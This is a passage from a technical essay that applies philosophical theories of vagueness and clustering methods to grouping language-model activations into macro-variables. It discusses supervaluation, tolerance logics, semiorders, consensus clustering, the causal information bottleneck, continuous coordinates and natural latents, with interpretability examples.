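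Vagueness differs from ordinary ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes questions that nobody could answer from questions that only a particular method can't answer. If the effects of real activations leave a wide gap, an experimenter with 30 prompts may not know where the gap is, but can find out by running more prompts.

Margins for error also apply to activations. Suppose an interpreter draws a line at a "Paris" probability of 0.57 and estimates each activation's probability from 1,000 sampled tokens, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.03. Even if the sampled shares match the true probabilities, the interpreter cannot be confident that a₃, at 0.58, is above the line, but can be confident that a₄, at 0.62, is. The interpreter knows where the line is, having chosen it, but does not know exactly where each activation lies.

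### True wherever we draw the line

*Supervaluationists* think that vague words have many admissible boundaries and that nobody has chosen among them. Fine argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that making a sentence more precise should preserve its truth-value. If a vague sentence could become either true or false depending on how we make it precise, then it is currently neither. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making it precise, and false if it is false under every one.

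This is easy to apply to the running example. Let the admissible partitions be those with the fewest classes of diameter at most 0.05. There are three of them, and they treat neighbours as follows:

| Pair | {a₁, a₂}, {a₃}, {a₄, a₅} | {a₁}, {a₂, a₃}, {a₄, a₅} | {a₁, a₂}, {a₃, a₄}, {a₅} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | Together | Apart | Together |
| a₂ and a₃ | Apart | Together | Apart |
| a₃ and a₄ | Apart | Apart | Together |
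| a₄ and a₅ | Together | Together | Apart |

The statement "a₁ and a₃ are in different classes" is true because all three partitions separate them. "a₁ and a₂ are in the same class" is neither true nor false, because it holds in some of the partitions but not in others. It is true that some pair of neighbours is in different classes, but this is not true of any particular pair.

Critics find that last result hard to accept for heaps, because supervaluationists have to say that some number of grains is the last to form a heap although no particular number is. For effect classes, the result is not odd if "true" means "true in all three partitions", because each partition separates some neighbours, but different partitions separate different neighbours.

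Dummett considered a version of this theory before rejecting it. He also objected that it treats words as vague only because nobody has bothered to make them precise, whereas making a word like "red" precise would destroy its point. He may be right about "red", but effect classes are vague only because nobody has decided how to make them precise.

A more damaging problem is deciding which partitions are admissible. Dummett notes that the range of acceptable sharpenings is itself indefinite. If we also admit single linkage, which puts all five activations together, "a₁ and a₃ are in different classes" is no longer true. The interpreter can use the theory to reason with a set of partitions, but still has to defend the choice of set. Methods that look for groups on which many clusterings agree have the same problem.

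### Degrees of membership

On another view, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, so an activation can be in class A to degree 0.75. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if p, then q" has degree 1 when q is at least as true as p. Otherwise, its degree is 1 minus the difference between the degrees of p and q.

If membership in A falls evenly from 1 for a₁ to 0 for a₅, then a₂ has degree 0.75, a₃ has 0.5 and a₄ has 0.25. Each of the four conditionals, such as "if a₁ is in A, then a₂ is in A", is true to degree 0.75. With 40 equal steps instead of four, each would be true to degree 0.975. Each step seems acceptable because it falls only slightly short of full truth, but the shortfalls add up along the chain, as effect distances do, and the conclusion is false.

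These degrees of membership depend on where we choose to let membership reach zero. We chose a "Paris" probability of 0.66, but if we choose 0.82 instead, a₅ is in A to degree 0.5. We now have to justify two boundaries instead of one, where full membership ends and where membership reaches zero. Some clustering methods compute degrees of membership from data, but then the degrees depend on the method.

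A single scale may also be too simple. Two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation, with no answer as to which is redder. Next-token distributions can differ in many more ways. For an interpreter who has already computed a distribution, a degree of membership may be a convenient summary, but it adds no information about the effect.

### Boundaries that move

*Contextualists* hold that the boundary of a vague word shifts as people use the word. Diana Raffman (1994) imagines someone going step by step through a series of colour patches from red to orange. When this person switches from "red" to "not red" at some patch, they also become disposed to call the few patches before it "not red", although they called them "red" a moment earlier. No two neighbouring patches fall on opposite sides of the boundary at the same time. Graff argues that what counts as "tall" depends on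 a speaker's interests. When we attend to two people of nearly the same height, their similarity becomes relevant and the boundary cannot lie between them, so we never find it by comparing such pairs.

The three partitions in the table could support a similar policy. For every pair of neighbours, at least one partition keeps them together, so an interpreter could always answer a question about two ε-similar activations by using a partition that does not separate them.

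The policy fails when we need a macro-variable. A causal model needs values for a₁ to a₅ all at once, and the only assignments that match the answer to every pairwise question are those that give all five the same value. Contextualism faces a related objection in its own field, that it explains how people behave as they go through a series but does not answer the argument about the heights or colours themselves. For a network, the classes are supposed to describe effects that do not change when someone asks about them.

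Graff's emphasis on interests transfers better. Graff (2000) observes in *Shifting Sands* that whether "enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes" leads to a sorites depends on those purposes. If Smith has to tip a scale that responds at a fixed weight, one grain can make the difference. Similarly, an operator who blocks an answer whenever the probability of a harmful token exceeds 0.60 has a reason to separate a₃ from a₄, which fits Kinney and Watson's proposal about utilities.

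Raffman's later theory is even closer to the situation of effect classes. She argues that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within one context. In a series of ballerinas' ages from 60 down to 20, a competent speaker could arbitrarily stop applying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5 without making a mistake. On her theory, a statement is true or false relative to a way of applying the word, and the step premise is false relative to every permissible way.

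For activations, this means that "a₁ and a₂ are in the same class" is true relative to two of the partitions in the table and false relative to the third. That seems right, but if the stopping places are arbitrary, reporting that an activation has value 2 of a macro-variable is uninformative unless the report also specifies the partition.

### Strict and tolerant membership

A more recent theory keeps the step premise and changes what it takes for a statement to be true. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, start with a sharp boundary and a tolerance relation, which need not be transitive. They then define two further kinds of membership:

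- An item is *tolerantly* in a class if it is similar to at least one member.
- An item is *strictly* in a class if everything similar to it is a member.

In the running example, the results depend on the boundary as follows:

| Class A | Strictly in A | Tolerantly in A |
|---|---|---|
| {a₁} | None | a₁, a₂ |
| {a₁, a₂} | a₁ | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
| {a₁, a₂, a₃} | a₁, a₂ | a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ |
| {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄} | a₁, a₂, a₃ | All five |

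A weaker version of the step premise now always holds. If a is strictly in A and b is similar to a, then b is in A. If c is also similar to b, then c is tolerantly in A. The guarantee therefore lasts for two steps but can fail at the third. For example, when A is {a₁, a₂}, a₁ is strictly in A, but a₄, three steps away, is not even tolerantly in A.

This works only if we give up some principle of classical logic. In the same example, a₃ is tolerantly in A. "If a₃ is in A, then a₄ is in A" is also tolerantly true, because on their definition a conditional is tolerantly true whenever its first part is not strictly true. Yet a₄ is not tolerantly in A, so we can no longer reliably infer the second part of a conditional from the first. *Vagueness, truth and permissive consequence* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2015) counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is tolerantly true whenever its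 premises are strictly true. Each step of the sorites is then valid, but joining valid steps no longer guarantees a valid argument, so transitivity now fails in the logic, as it did in the similarity relation.

The theory uses a precise similarity relation, which its creators acknowledge may seem odd in an account of vagueness, but we want precision for ε-similarity. The theory also resembles the rough sets described earlier, though it is more demanding. The rough-set method counted a₃ as definitely inside the target {a₃, a₄, a₅}, but strict membership excludes a₃ because it is similar to a₂, which is outside the target.

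An interpreter could use this to label each activation as strictly in, strictly out or borderline. If an activation is strictly in, changing its effect by up to ε cannot take it out of the class. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022) show in *Tolerance and degrees of truth* that three values are also enough to bring their theory and Nicholas Smith's degree theory under a common framework.

But the label presupposes a boundary, which the theory does not supply. The labels also conflict with the other guarantee we might want, that all members of a class have nearly the same effect. Suppose activations can give "Paris" any probability between 0 and 1. An activation is strictly in a class only if the class includes every probability within ε of its own, so away from the ends of the scale, a class must be at least 2ε wide to have any strict members. If we limit the diameter to ε to keep the effects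 similar, every activation away from the ends is borderline.

### Semiorders

Economists found the same relation in preferences. The usual theory assumes that indifference is transitive, so options fall into classes of equally good ones. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences in how much they like things. In his best-known example, the sugar in 401 cups of coffee rises from one cube to five in steps of one hundredth of a cube. Someone who prefers the first cup to the last may still be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups.

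He replaced the transitive relation with a *semiorder*. In the usual modern form, this is a relation ≻ in which nothing is above itself and which satisfies two conditions for all a, b, c and d:

- If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

The relation ≻ has these properties if a ≻ b means that a exceeds b by more than a fixed threshold ε on a numerical scale. Two items a and b are indifferent when neither a ≻ b nor b ≻ a. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, conversely, every finite semiorder comes from some numerical scale and threshold.

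A semiorder can preserve much of the information that a partition discards. At ε = 0.05, a₁ is below three of the other activations and above none. Subtracting the number of activations above each one from the number below it gives a₁ to a₅ scores of −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3, which recovers their full order from threshold comparisons alone. Similarly, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes transitive indifference as an idealisation that sets the just-noticeable difference to zero, and notes that positive thresholds make a person's utility scale almost unique.

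This works when effects lie on a line, as they do with two tokens. With four tokens it can fail:

| Activation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| b₂ | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| b₃ | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| b₄ | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Each activation in the cycle b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ is 0.04 from the next, and b₄ is 0.04 from b₁, but b₁ and b₃ are 0.08 apart, as are b₂ and b₄. At ε = 0.05, four points on a line cannot have this pattern of similarities. If b₁ and b₃ were more than ε apart on a line, the interval of points within ε of both would be shorter than ε. Both b₂ and b₄ would have to lie in that interval, so they would be within ε of each other. The comparisons therefore do not come from a semiorder, and the four activations cannot be placed on a single scale.

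### Goodman's repair and its collapse

We can use similarity to define a transitive relation even when similarity itself is not transitive. Nelson Goodman did this for colours in *The Structure of Appearance*. Two patches that match may differ in what else they match, so he counted two shades as identical if and only if they match exactly the same things.

Let N(a) be the set of all activations ε-similar to a. By Goodman's criterion, a and b are equivalent when N(a) = N(b). If N(a) = N(b) and N(b) = N(c), then N(a) = N(c), so the relation is transitive and partitions the activations without a clustering algorithm.

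In the running example at ε = 0.05, the sets are:

- N(a₁) = {a₁, a₂}
- N(a₂) = {a₁, a₂, a₃}
- N(a₃) = {a₂, a₃, a₄}
- N(a₄) = {a₃, a₄, a₅}
- N(a₅) = {a₄, a₅}

All five are different, so each activation is in a class of its own. The tolerance has had no effect on the result.

This was not bad luck. Suppose that activations can give "Paris" every probability in some interval, and that the interval is longer than 2ε. Write p(a) for the probability under a, and take any a and b with p(a) < p(b). We can always find an activation that is ε-similar to one of them but not the other:

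1. If p(b) is more than ε above p(a), then b itself is ε-similar to b but not to a.
2. If the two are at most ε apart and the interval extends above p(a) + ε, choose an activation with a probability just above p(a) + ε. It is ε-similar to b but not to a.
3. If the two are at most ε apart and the interval does not extend above p(a) + ε, it must extend below p(a) − ε, because it is longer than 2ε. Choose an activation with a probability of exactly p(a) − ε. It is ε-similar to a but not to b.

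So N(a) = N(b) only if p(a) = p(b), which makes Goodman's relation the same as exact effect equivalence. For example, activations that give "Paris" probabilities of 0.540 and 0.541 are in different classes at ε = 0.05, because an activation that gives it 0.5905 is within 0.05 of the second but not the first.

On a shorter interval, some values still merge. If the possible probabilities run from 0.50 to 0.58, those between 0.53 and 0.55 are within 0.05 of every other possible value, so they form one class. Each remaining value is still in a class of its own.

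Goodman's criterion works when ε-similarity is already transitive, since it returns the same classes. Otherwise it errs in the opposite direction from single linkage. A new activation can add a difference between N(a) and N(b) but can never remove one, so more data can only split Goodman's classes, whereas it can only merge existing single-linkage classes.

Dummett used a similar argument against Goodman. He imagined an observer whose sight is so poor that they can tell apart only four positions. By Goodman's criterion, this observer perceives a continuum of different positions, because for any two positions there is a third that they can distinguish from one but not from the other. So the supposed facts about how things look to the observer merely copy the physical facts. Dummett didn't object to the criterion as a definition, but thought it failed to define how things look. An interpreter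 has the same reason to reject it, since the point of ε was to ignore small differences in effect.

### Is the rule itself incoherent?

Dummett concluded that the use of words like "red" is inconsistent. If we apply "red" just by looking, he argued, we must apply it to both or neither of two patches that we cannot tell apart. But a series of patches, each indistinguishable from the next, can lead from red to blue, so someone who follows this rule will have to call a blue patch red. Wright (2007), in *Wang's Paradox*, disputes the conclusion but thinks that nobody before Dummett had properly appreciated how deep a crisis for common sense the paradox involves.

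An interpreter can be inconsistent in the same way by claiming both that activations with nearly the same effect always have the same value of a macro-variable and that the variable has more than one value. In the full activation space, these claims contradict each other at any tolerance above zero. Unlike a speaker of English, the interpreter can replace the first claim with the diameter guarantee, that activations with the same value have nearly the same effect. Many partitions satisfy this guarantee.

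Dummett also exempted comparisons with a fixed standard. If everyone carried a colour chart, and "red" meant "not discriminably different from some shade in this part of the chart", the word could be consistent and precise. "ε-similar to a₃" and "on the plateau around this reference activation" are descriptions of this kind. Each is consistent on its own, but such descriptions can overlap, so they need not form a partition.

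### Whether looking the same is transitive

In *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001), Graff argued that looking the same is transitive, although Dummett, Goodman and many others had taken it as obvious that it is not. If two things look the same and one looks red, then surely the other looks red too. But if all neighbours in a series from red to orange looked the same, this truism would fail somewhere in the series, because the first item looks red and the last does not.

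Her thesis adds an argument about an observer like Dummett's. Suppose someone cannot distinguish the positions of clock hands less than 90° apart, and sees three translucent hands, a red one at twelve, a yellow one at two and a blue one at four. The yellow hand should appear to be in the same place as the red one, making an orange hand, and in the same place as the blue one, making a green hand. But the red and blue hands appear to be in different places, so the yellow hand would have to appear in two places at once. Graff concludes that no such observer could exist.

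Graff's opponents appeal to gradual change. If we cannot see very small changes, each stage of a slow process should look the same as the next, and transitivity would then make the first stage look the same as the last. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, defend one such proof, by Wright, against her criticism. She had replied that the change may only seem continuous and may really look like a series of tiny jumps, or else that our powers of discrimination are infinite.

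Whatever the truth about human vision, ε-similarity is intransitive, because we define it by a distance that we can compute, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are a counterexample to transitivity. Graff's truism has a counterpart for networks, but it concerns exact equality. If F(a) = F(b) and a gives "Paris" more than 0.57, then so does b. The inference fails for a₂ and a₃, which are only ε-similar.

She warns that a patch may look different beside its left-hand neighbour than beside its right-hand one. If it does, the fact that it matches both neighbours does not show that looking the same is intransitive. An experimenter would make a similar mistake by comparing a₁ with a₂ on one prompt, a₂ with a₃ on another, and a₁ with a₃ on a third. Because the effect of a₂ can change with the prompt, near-equality could appear to fail transitivity even if it is transitive on every prompt. All three comparisons have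 to use the same prompts, so that F(a₂) does not change between them.

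## Macro-variables that do not rest on one threshold

Every approximate grouping so far has depended on a tolerance ε, a clustering algorithm, or both. An interpreter can try to avoid relying on a single ε by keeping only the groups that many clusterings share, letting activations belong partly to a class, replacing the classes with a continuous coordinate, or looking for a variable whose defining conditions can hold approximately. Each approach still requires a choice, but some of these choices affect the result more than others.

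### Keeping what many clusterings share

Consensus clustering runs a clustering many times and records which items end up in the same cluster. *Multiple kernel learning for integrative consensus clustering of omic datasets* describes the original version, in which each run clusters a random subset of the items with the same algorithm. *Consensus clustering and functional interpretation of gene-expression data* varies the algorithm instead, because different algorithms cluster the same data differently. An interpreter could vary the prompts, the algorithm and ε together.

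Let s(a, b) be the share of the resulting partitions that put activations a and b in the same class. The pairs with s(a, b) = 1 form an equivalence relation, because if every partition puts a with b and b with c, then every partition puts a with c. We call the classes with more than one member *cores* and leave the remaining activations unassigned. A supervaluationist would say it is true that two members of the same core are in the same class.

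Complete agreement is a strict requirement. In the running example, three partitions have the fewest classes possible when every class must have diameter at most 0.05. No pair is in the same class in all three, so there are no cores.

We could accept pairs that are together in a large enough share of the partitions, but the resulting relation can again fail to be transitive. Let D(a, b) = 1 − s(a, b) be the share of partitions that separate a and b. Any partition that separates a from c must also separate a from b or b from c, so D obeys the triangle inequality, and a cutoff on D works like a tolerance on effects. In the running example, a₁ and a₂ are together in two of the three partitions, a₂ and a₃ in one, and a₁ and a₃ in none. If we require a pair to be together in at least a third of the partitions, we accept (a₁, a₂) and (a₂, a₃) but not (a₁, a₃).

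An interpreter who reports only the pairs that stay together across a range of thresholds has also implicitly chosen a single tolerance, the lowest ε in the range. Single linkage produces nested classes, so raising ε can merge classes but never split them. The pairs that stay together from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.10 are therefore exactly the pairs that are together at 0.01.

Cores are still useful when the data contain real groups with a few ambiguous members. *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering* (Li and Cao, 2026) proves this for k-means and similar methods. Suppose each true group lies within a distance R of its centre, and any two centres are at least 2R + m apart, with m > 0. A point at depth s is at most R − s from its own centre. By the triangle inequality, it is at least R + m + s from any other centre, so its own centre is closer by at least m + 2s. Assigning a deep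 point to the wrong group therefore adds a lot to the loss that the method minimizes, so a clustering with nearly the lowest possible loss can misplace few such points, if any. Its errors are concentrated near the edges of the groups.

For k-means, Li and Cao measure how hard a dataset is to cluster with the condition number (R/m)². The larger it is, the more points a nearly optimal clustering may misplace. As m approaches zero, the guarantee no longer limits the number of misplaced points, so it gives no basis for grouping effects that vary evenly. They also suggest running the algorithm repeatedly as a practical test. If the runs reach similar values of the k-means objective but return very different partitions, the data probably do not determine a partition.

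### Stable clusters without real groups

Stable output does not imply that the data contain real groups. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, call an algorithm stable if two large random samples from the same distribution lead to almost the same clustering. They prove that, whether or not the data contain groups, an algorithm that minimises an objective function is stable if exactly one clustering has the lowest value and the value of the algorithm's output approaches that minimum as samples grow.

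Suppose activations give "Paris" probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any number of classes k, the best k-means clustering divides this range into k equal intervals. With k = 4, large samples will reliably put the boundaries near 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, although nothing about the network changes at those values. With k = 5, the boundaries will just as reliably fall near 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Resampling alone would suggest that each set of boundaries is real. Changing k shows that they are not, because almost all of them move.

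Another example shows that stability may depend little on the number of groups. Ben-David and colleagues take points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and run k-means with three clusters. Splitting either interval gives the same sum of squared distances, so the result varies between samples. If one interval contains slightly more of the points, splitting it gives a smaller sum and the result becomes stable, although three clusters is still the wrong number.

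These results apply to an ideal algorithm that always finds the global minimum of its objective. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) argues that this makes the theorem look more damaging than it is in practice. Actual k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in a local minimum. If there are two well-separated groups and we ask for three clusters, k-means with a reasonable starting procedure splits one group in about half of the runs and the other group in the rest, and this instability correctly indicates that three clusters are too many.

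Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that the amount of data close to the cluster boundaries limits how unstable a clustering can be. High instability is therefore evidence that boundaries run through crowded regions, and an interpreter can use it to reject a grouping. They also give examples of stable clusterings whose boundaries run through crowded regions, so stability alone isn't enough to confirm a grouping.

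Another sensible check is to compare the result with results from data that have no groups. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, tested consensus clustering on simulated data from a single cluster. A standard stability score improved as they asked for more classes and was best at ten, the largest number they tried. They then built a method that compares each score with scores from simulated single-cluster data, and applied it to seven published medical datasets. The original studies of two of these datasets, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, had reported seven subtypes, but John and colleagues found no significant evidence of any grouping in either.

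Their baseline is a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cluster. Activations spread evenly along a curve would not look like one Gaussian cluster, so beating this baseline does not establish that there are gaps. *Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks* uses a different baseline, the share of partitions in which a pair would be together if the partitions were independent. This can show that clusterings agree more than chance would explain, but clusterings of evenly spread effects can also agree more than chance would explain.

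### Soft membership and the causal information bottleneck

Merging two activations simplifies a description but loses any difference between their effects. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) introduces the *causal information bottleneck*, which measures both the simplification and the loss in bits.

Let X be the micro-state (here, the activation), Y the outcome (the next token) and T the macro-variable. An *encoder* q(t | x) gives the probability that micro-state x belongs to state t of T. If these probabilities are all 0 or 1, the encoder is an ordinary partition. Otherwise, some micro-states belong partly to more than one state of T.

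The method uses two quantities:

- The mutual information I(X; T) is the number of bits that T reveals about X. A low value means that T compresses X heavily.
- The causal information gain I_c(Y | do(T)) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when an experimenter sets T.

To set T to t, the experimenter picks a micro-state with probability proportional to q(t | x) and sets X to it. This assumes a uniform prior over the possible micro-states. The best encoder minimises

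I(X; T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)),

where β ≥ 0 is the trade-off parameter. Simoes and colleagues also write the objective as (1 − γ) I(X; T) − γ I_c(Y | do(T)), with γ = β/(1 + β). At γ = 0 only compression counts, so the best T reveals nothing about X. At γ = 1 only control over the outcome counts.

They prove that the method can recover exact causal classes. If γ = 1 and T has exactly as many states as there are causal classes, every optimal encoder gives each class its own state. The proof uses the fact that a mixture of two different distributions has more uncertainty than the two have on average. Merging micro-states with different effects therefore reduces control, while merging micro-states with the same effect does not.

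In three small simulated systems, the method recovered the correct classes at γ = 1 in 100%, 98% and 95% of runs. One system had four binary variables representing mutations in a mouse gene. Two of the mutations had a much larger effect together than separately, a third partly protected against their combined effect, and the fourth had no effect. The method found the four correct states even though the strain of mouse influenced both the mutations and the outcome.

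The theorem's limiting case is not much help for a language model's activations, because almost every activation has its own effect and a T with one state per causal class would simplify very little. The interesting results come from smaller values of γ or fewer states, where the trade-off parameter serves the same purpose as ε.

We can calculate the correspondence for a simple pair. Suppose two activations give "Paris" probabilities of 0.5 − δ/2 and 0.5 + δ/2 in a two-token vocabulary, and the experimenter picks each equally often. By a standard result in information theory, no encoder can make T carry more than δ² times as much information about the token as it carries about the activation. The objective is therefore at least

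(1 − βδ²) I(X; T).

If β is at most 1/δ², the lowest possible value is zero, and we reach it by putting both activations in one state. If β is larger, an encoder that separates them slightly does better. With β = 400, the method merges the pair when δ is at most 0.05 and starts to separate it when δ is larger, so for this pair, choosing β = 400 is the same as choosing ε = 0.05.

The correspondence is different for rarer tokens. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 start to separate once β exceeds about 196, so they are treated differently at β = 400 even though they are only 0.02 apart. This happens because β weights information, and the same difference in probability carries more information when the token is rare.

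Soft membership has an advantage over the degrees of truth in the previous section because its degrees follow from the objective, so we don't have to decide by hand where membership reaches zero. They still depend on β, the number of states and how often each activation occurs. Simoes and colleagues observed that different values of γ often gave the same amount of control, so the exact choice of γ may matter little in those cases. Their method handles only discrete variables, and they leave continuous ones to future work.

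### A coordinate instead of classes

An interpreter who uses a continuous macro-variable does not have to draw boundaries. The sum x + 2y in the earlier two-coordinate example is one such variable.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a more complex example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will end. To do this, it tracks how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens rather than characters.

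The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace captures 95% of their variance. Using a method that breaks activations into *features*, the team also found ten features that respond to the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50.

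These overlapping ranges resemble the maximal sets of a tolerance relation. We could turn them into classes by assigning each count to its strongest feature, but this would discard information that the model preserves. When a count falls between two features, their relative strengths indicate its position along the curve. Together, the ten features closely reconstruct all 150 averages.

The team tested whether the model uses the curve by changing the apparent character count in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for a different count. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

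The task also shows why any fixed division of the curve would be arbitrary. The line width in this prompt was 50 characters. The word "tin" and the space before it take four characters, so the word fits if the current count is at most 46. "Aluminum" and its space take nine, so it fits only if the count is at most 41. A given next word and line width set a natural boundary between the counts that lead to a line break and those that do not. The boundary moves when either changes, so a variable that works for all words and widths has to separate nearly every count. The model's own representation is less precise than that, since classifiers the team trained to read the count from an activation had a typical error of about five characters.

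Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, provide further evidence that such a coordinate matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to arrange its activations for character counts along an idealised helix, without training it on correct outputs. The average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on the outputs reduced it to 4.6.

However, the coordinate was only part of the explanation. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Training only the geometry raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved coordinates into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. The training must also have changed something outside the identified coordinates. An interpreter who finds a clean curve still has to test whether position on the curve determines the effect.

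### Belief states and structure at every scale

A network may also represent a fractal set, which is neither a smooth curve nor a few separate groups. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports experiments with transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a process keeps a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each hidden state given the tokens so far. For one process, called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal. In the experiments, a two-dimensional projection of the network's final activations closely matched this fractal.

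The belief state determines the predictions for all later tokens, so it is a natural macro-variable. But a fractal has structure at every scale, which can make a tolerance hard to choose even when there are gaps. For example, start with the numbers from 0 to 1, remove the middle half, then remove the middle half of each remaining piece, and continue forever. If the remaining numbers are probabilities of "Paris", the classes depend on ε as follows:

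| Tolerance ε | Is ε-similarity transitive? | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Yes | 2 |
| 0.10 | Yes | 4 |
| 0.02 | Yes | 8 |

We can double the number of classes as often as we like by choosing a small enough ε. Approximate equivalence can be transitive at many different tolerances on the same set, so transitivity does not single out one grouping. The coordinate preserves all of these groupings.

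### What a continuous variable gives up

A high-level model with two classes specifies only two effects, while one with a continuous coordinate needs a function that gives the effect at every value. A label for two equally common classes takes one bit, but a coordinate between 0 and 1, rounded to the nearest hundredth, can take almost seven. Coarser rounding would simplify the description but bring back bins and their edges.

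One coordinate may also not be enough, since an exact description of effects that vary in six independent ways needs at least six. Gurnee and colleagues add that finding a suitable coordinate takes researchers a lot of time. It is easiest for a known quantity, such as a character count, and much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to arrange on a scale. But they also describe a long list of separate features as a "complexity tax" that a good coordinate can reduce.

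Intervening on one coordinate can also be ambiguous. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These add up to 24, so nobody can increase exercise without reducing something else, and the effect on their health depends on what they reduce. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so raising one likewise means lowering others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing only one of the six numbers that locate an activation in the character-count subspace would usually move it off the curve. An interpreter therefore has to specify both the coordinate and the path along which an intervention changes it.

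### Natural latents

Two interpreters may describe the same network with different macro-variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one modeller can be sure that another modeller's variables determine their own. They consider *latent* variables, which a modeller uses to explain observations but does not observe directly.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations. A latent Λ is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

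- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The error ε_med is the information that they still share, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either set of observations is enough to determine Λ. The error ε_red is the largest uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing only one set, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε_red.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. We can estimate it from any sizeable part of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one part gives us almost no further information about a distant part.

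The main theorem compares two latents. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation with error ε_med, and Λ′ satisfies redundancy with error ε_red. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In words, anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′ with at most that much uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but a short calculation also works:

1. We can split the uncertainty as H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁). The last term is at most ε_red.
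2. The first term is at most I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(X₁; Λ′ | Λ, X₂), because adding X₂ to Λ′ can't reduce the information about X₁.
3. The first part of this sum is at most ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′ | X₂), and therefore at most ε_red.

If two interpreters both find approximate natural latents for the same observations, each can nearly recover the other's variable. The errors do not build up as they do along an ε-chain, because the theorem applies directly to any two such variables. With ten of them, the same bound holds for the first and tenth as for any other pair.

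Natural latents are also the only latents that guarantee translation to every other mediating latent. Another modeller could use X₁ or X₂ itself as the latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent that can be recovered in either case must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med = 0. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side was more common in the first. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

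The variable "which side is more common" divides a continuous quantity into two classes at a sharp boundary of ½. The error is small because few biases are close enough to ½ to leave the result in doubt. But this variable is not a natural latent, because the exact share of heads in the first batch helps us predict the second batch even once we know that heads was more common in the first.

The bias, by contrast, satisfies mediation exactly, but it is a real number that no finite number of flips can determine exactly, so we have to round it before the redundancy error can be small. If we round too finely, one batch will often leave us unsure of the rounded value. If we round too coarsely, the batches will still share information that the rounded value does not capture. The rounding width replaces ε, but now we can calculate the errors that each width causes.

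The theory assumes that the two modellers agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide them into X₁ and X₂, and that both latents at least approximately satisfy mediation. A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know that quantity. The bound also gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two sets of 500.

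To apply this to a network, an interpreter could patch an activation into two sets of prompts and let X₁ and X₂ be the tokens the model produces for each set. A natural latent would be something about the activation that the interpreter could infer from either X₁ or X₂ alone. It would depend on the choice of prompts and on how often each activation occurs, because both affect the probabilities.

### Two tight groups and a thin bridge

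To compare the four constructions, suppose 213 activations have the following effects in a two-token vocabulary:

- **Lower group:** 100 activations give "Paris" probabilities of 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, with 20 activations at each value.
- **Upper group:** 100 activations give it 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, again with 20 at each value.
- **Bridge:** 13 activations give it 0.26, 0.30, 0.34 and so on up to 0.74.

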